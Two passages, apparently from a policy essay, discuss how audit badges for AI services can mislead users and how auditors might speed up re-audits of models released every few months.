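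Even a good report can reassure people too much, because most users will see a badge and never read the exclusions. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) questions whether server enclaves solve the privacy problem that AI creates for encrypted messages. Regulators could ban general badges such as "independently audited" and require labels to state the specific claim and its expiry date. That would help business customers more than a patient who wants a quick answer on her phone, and an accurate one-line label is hard to write.

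Finally, when a provider releases a model every two months, auditors can avoid repeating much of a six-month audit each time, because a new model needn't change where the provider stores chats or how it separates accounts. They could reuse those conclusions, check the records of the new training run and repeat the attacks. This can take weeks instead of months. The approach is weakest for a model with abilities that nobody has tested before, because auditors would have to invent new tests while the provider waits. If a regime never makes providers wait, it will sometimes approve a model before anyone understands it.
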